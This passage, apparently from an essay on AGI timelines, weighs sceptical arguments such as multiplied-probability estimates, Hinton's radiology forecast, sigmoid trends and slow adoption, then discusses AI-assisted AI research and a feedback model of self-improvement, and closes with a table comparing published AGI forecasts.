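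Under this rule, a long stall is quite possible. In 1960, when machine translation research was about 11 years old, the rule would have given a 27% chance that the next major method was at least 30 years away, and it did take about 30 years to arrive. The rule also estimates only when the next major method will arrive. That method could be the wrong one for AGI, or AGI might need two.

Alexander's other point is stronger. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They now have the computers to test a promising method at full scale almost immediately. After 2003, the effort to finish the human genome had no sponsor with comparable resources in place.

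### Ten hurdles multiplied together

Sceptics can also grant that no single obstacle is decisive and argue that there are too many of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks by 2043 at human cost or less. They split the question into ten steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the others had gone well:

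| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |

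The product is 0.4%. The goal is harder to reach than general capability as defined here, because it includes physical work and a price limit. But leaving out the factor for robots only raises the product to 0.7%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a low number even when each step looks likely. The method is valid if each probability takes the earlier successes into account, but that is hard to do. In an invented example, AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if progress is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is 30%, because each success makes it more likely that progress is easy, and so that the next step will succeed. The correct figures to multiply are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%.

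Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know about this problem and say that their figures would be far lower without the adjustment. Critics still doubt that they adjusted enough. If chip production grows as much as the fifth step requires, many of the new factories will probably be outside Taiwan, so a war in Taiwan would do less damage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that their figure for war might therefore be too pessimistic. A list of separate hurdles can also miss that progress on one step can compensate for difficulty on another, as when a much more efficient algorithm makes up for expensive chips.

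The list also includes five events that could derail AI but none that could speed it up, such as an international race or an expensive early AGI that solves the remaining scientific problems. Suppose three such events each have a 5% chance of putting AI back on course when it would otherwise have missed the date. With all the other numbers unchanged, the result rises from 0.4% to 14.5%. If each has a 1% chance, the result is still 3.3%. Speeding AI up enough may be harder than derailing it, because AI that misses the date may miss it by decades. But adding a few unlikely events changes the result too much for it to support a claim of less than 1%.

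Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported their estimates partly with a table of failed forecasts about self-driving cars. Their record ends in 2023, when Waymo gave about 10,000 paid rides a week. By March 2026 it gave about 50 times as many, so driving no longer suggests that AI can't master a difficult job in the physical world. It still shows that insiders can expect success several years too early, because the forecasts did fail. Google's project took 11 years to reach a public driverless service, which is less than the 17 years left until 2043, the end date for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates.

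### Radiologists and factories

They also cite a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better at interpreting medical scans within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Ten years later, the profession is doing well. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, about 1,200, and the average American radiologist earned almost 50% more than in 2015. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

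His forecast was about both capability and jobs. He was partly right about capability, since programs soon matched radiologists at finding certain abnormalities in certain kinds of scan. But each program typically covered only a few findings, and many did worse on scans from hospitals whose data the developers had not used. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures. If software makes each scan cheaper to read, hospitals may order more scans. The number of radiologists is therefore a poor measure of how good the software is, and we can't conclude from it that AI has stalled.

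Narayanan and Kapoor expect this pattern almost everywhere. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn how to work with them, and whole organisations change. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

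Narayanan's main example is electricity. Steam-powered factories had one big engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The benefit came after they realised they could bring power to any point on the floor and so arrange the machines around the work. The change took 40 years and involved new training and labour laws as well as new buildings. He expects AI agents to disappoint in the same way as "drop-in replacements" for workers.

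The comparison with electricity fits AI that lacks continual learning much better than AI that has it. Companies can hire people without redesigning themselves because a new employee can learn how a factory works and adapt to it, which an electric motor can't do. An AI system with general capability would by definition be able to do much of what a new employee does. Law, liability and customers' trust would still slow its deployment, as they did Waymo's.

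Slow adoption would delay the effects of AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI itself is far away. Karpathy expects AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that the economy has had for two and a half centuries, so one could expect both AGI and ordinary growth. More intelligence doesn't always make a product more useful. In December 2026 Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra smarter than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, and kept using mainly Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's opinion, but it shows how a smarter model can leave daily work unchanged.

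### How long a trend lasts

People who think AI will stall often say that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that rise steeply and then flatten. Scott Alexander agrees in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), but points out that the slogan can't be used to predict when a curve will flatten. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to slow. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model landed well above their curve.

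He prefers to model what drives the trend, such as spending on data centres. For people who distrust such models, he falls back on Lindy's Law. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, so the formula gives a 50% chance that the trend lasts at least seven more and a 22% chance that it ends within two.

These figures depend heavily on the starting date. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 50% if we count from 2024, when progress seems to have sped up, but about 3% if we count from the first neural networks in the 1950s. The rule also assumes that we are seeing the trend at a random point in its life, but people may pay the most attention to AI because its growth has become spectacular, which could happen near the end of the trend.

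Alexander's examples of trends that outlasted predictions are a selected sample, as are famous stalls. His essay also includes the airspeed record, which levelled off at about 3,500 km/h. In 1995, the triple product of tokamaks had been rising steeply for 26 years, and Lindy's Law would have given a 4% chance that the rise would end within a year. The rise did end then, largely because nobody built a bigger machine.

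AI could run into the same limit. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Bits In, Bits Out* argues that investment can't keep growing at recent rates without reaching impossible sums. Alexander reports that forecasters who study the inputs expect scaling to continue at the current rate for a few more years. After that, progress will have to come more from better methods, and whether it slows depends partly on who is doing the research.

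### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones, which fusion researchers could not do with tokamaks. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude produced more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those percentages. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

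Both companies have reasons to make progress look fast, and the share of research that AI does is different from how much it speeds up the research. If Claude did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. At 80%, it would go five times as fast, and the remaining human work would limit the speed.

Whether AI research can take off depends on how strongly progress feeds back into itself. Let *H* be the progress that people would make alone in a year, and suppose that each unit of progress makes AI better at research, which yields *r* further units. The total is

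*H* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *H* / (1 − *r*).

With *r* at 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. At 1, the sum has no limit, and progress could continue without further human contributions. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), which corresponds to an *r* of 0.5 (range about 0.2 to 0.7). This generously assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up. By this rough measure, the feedback is substantial but not yet self-sustaining.

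The formula treats *r* as fixed, but it could rise as models improve or fall as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Experiments also need computing power, and better ideas can reduce the amount needed but not eliminate it. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering for a research paper without producing results that the researchers accepted. If agents' research judgement improves slowly, *r* may stay below 1 for a long time.

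NIF is the closest parallel among the older projects, and it supports the people who expect rapid change, because its gain jumped once the fuel began to heat itself. NIF's scientists could calculate where that threshold was. AI research may have a similar one, but nobody has shown that it does.

Narayanan treats self-improvement as the one development that could make AI's future effects unlike those of past technologies. He takes it seriously, but he doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

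### The spread of forecasts

Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from a couple of years away to after mid-century. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has separate questions for weaker and stronger definitions of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

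| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AI that can replace an employee | About 2035 |
| Superforecasters | AGI | 2047 |
| Experts | AGI | 2050 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Nearly all valuable tasks at human cost | Less than 1% likely by 2043 |

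The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. In the institute's survey, AGI means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The survey's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the typical expert considered 80% likely, so the experts' implied overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

Most of the remaining disagreement seems to be about whether the abilities AI still lacks will come from the process that produced its existing ones. People who expect more computing power and AI-assisted research to supply continual learning and sound judgement can extend recent trends to a date around 2030. Those who think each gap needs its own discovery, made at the speed of human research, can't rely on such trends and expect a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark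 results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to make the later forecasts earlier, but a weaker one for abilities the benchmarks don't measure.
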